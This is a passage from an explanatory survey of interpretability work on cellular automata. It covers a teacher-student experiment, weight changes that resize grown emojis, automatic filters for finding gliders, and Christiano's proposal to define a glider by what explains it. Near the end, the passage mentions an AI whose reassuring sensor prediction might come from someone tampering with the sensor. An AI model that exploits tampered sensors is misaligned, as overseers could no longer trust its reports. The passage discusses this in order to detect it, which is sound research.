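- In the first version, the student received the teacher's channels for the first half of training only and had to manage without them in the test. It reached 80% accuracy with three to four examples of each digit. An automaton without a teacher needed about four, and other networks of the same size needed ten or eleven.
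- In the second, the student received the channels during both training and testing. It then did far better than the other networks, which had no such help.
- In the third, the teacher had seen only the digits 0 to 5. Its channels still helped a student to learn all ten.

The third result is the most informative, because hidden channels that contained only templates for the teacher's six digits should be of little use for the other four. The result therefore supports the claim that the channels represent general features such as edges. But the student learns its own way of using the channels, so, like a probe, it may rely on information that the teacher never uses. Interchange interventions inside the teacher would test more directly what the teacher does with its channels.

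### Changing what an automaton grows

Researchers can also control a trained automaton without knowing how it works. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, describe the mechanistic interpretability of neural cellular automata's weights as "largely unexplored". They studied automata that grow an emoji from a single cell, and looked for small weight changes that would alter the emoji's size.

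Hartl and colleagues changed each of the network's two weight matrices by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. The first matrix is 96 by 96 and the second 32 by 96, so the change takes 96 + 96 + 32 + 96 = 320 numbers, 2.6% as many as the network's 12,416 parameters. One such change controls the emoji's width and another its height. The strength of the change is proportional to the logarithm of the scaling factor, so doubling the size and halving it require equal and opposite changes.

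Hartl and colleagues trained the two changes on a blue fish in 25 combinations of width and height. The changes also produced sizes not included in training. Without further training, they resized a different fish, a lizard and a fire extinguisher, mostly preserving the details inside each shape. All these automata share a set of base weights, and Hartl and colleagues don't expect the changes to transfer to automata trained separately.

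Hartl and colleagues also searched for such directions in existing weights. They trained about 25,000 automata from the same base, each to grow a different image, and calculated the directions in which their weights varied most. The first two directions correlated with the width and height of the images, at −0.71 and −0.73. They then tested these correlations by moving an automaton's weights along each direction. The shape became narrower or flatter, although the images also changed in brightness.

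These directions are nearly perpendicular to the two that Hartl and colleagues had trained on the fish. The cosine similarity is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Different changes to the rule can therefore produce the same change in size. Other directions added a black outline or split a shape in two. An attempt to transfer the ability to regenerate failed.

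The changes transferred from the fish to the lizard as predicted, which makes them useful controls. This doesn't show how the cells determine when the shape is large enough. That information must pass from cell to cell during growth, and Hartl and colleagues did not trace it.

### Detecting gliders automatically

The filter for majority rules needs a description of each domain before it can find particles, and for a learned rule, nobody may know what to look for. *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) presents two methods that don't need such a description. One measures how sensitive the automaton is to small disturbances at each point. The other calculates how much information is needed for the best possible prediction of what happens near that point. Both found particles and domains in several kinds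 of automata.

Finding structures is easier than classifying them. In elementary Rule 54, the second filter detects structures against the background but can't tell the four kinds apart. *A Physics-Based Approach to Unsupervised Discovery of Coherent Structures in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2017) separates them by grouping points according to what their past implies about their future. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) uses similar local measures to identify the roles of particles in a majority rule. It notes that averages over the whole grid would not even show that the particles exist. But measures based only on observation can't show that a particle affects the answer.

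In December 2022, Paul Christiano proposed defining a structure by what it explains. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, his post for the Alignment Research Center, presents a thought experiment in which scientists see only two cells of a Life grid. The cells, A and B, lie 25 places apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to travel from one to the other. Each is alive 0.1% of the time. If the cells were independent, A would be alive and B alive 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time, but the scientists observe this 0.01% of the time. They train a model that reproduces the data and want to find whatever in it corresponds to a glider.

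Suppose the model works by simulating a Life grid that starts from random cells. A simple argument that treats all cells as independent implies no connection between A and B. A better argument includes the chance that the five cells of a glider appear at random, nothing gets in the way, and the glider passes A and then B. This gives a predicted rate of 0.004%, much closer to the observed rate. A program can then check whether these events happened in the model in a particular case. If they did, a glider was the cause, and the scientists don't have to recognise it themselves.

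The intended use is in AI safety. People might want to know whether an AI predicts a reassuring sensor reading because all is well or because someone has tampered with the sensor. Both cases produce the same reading, so people can tell them apart only by the chain of events inside the model.

Christiano points out a serious problem with gliders that come from a gun. They travel from A to B like any other glider, but in the explanation gliders form by chance at the start, so the detector would report an anomaly when the scientists wanted it to report a glider. A possible remedy is to look for the latest common cause of the two signals, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever produced it. Christiano was unsure whether this would work, partly because it isn't clear what a correlation between A and B means in a single case.
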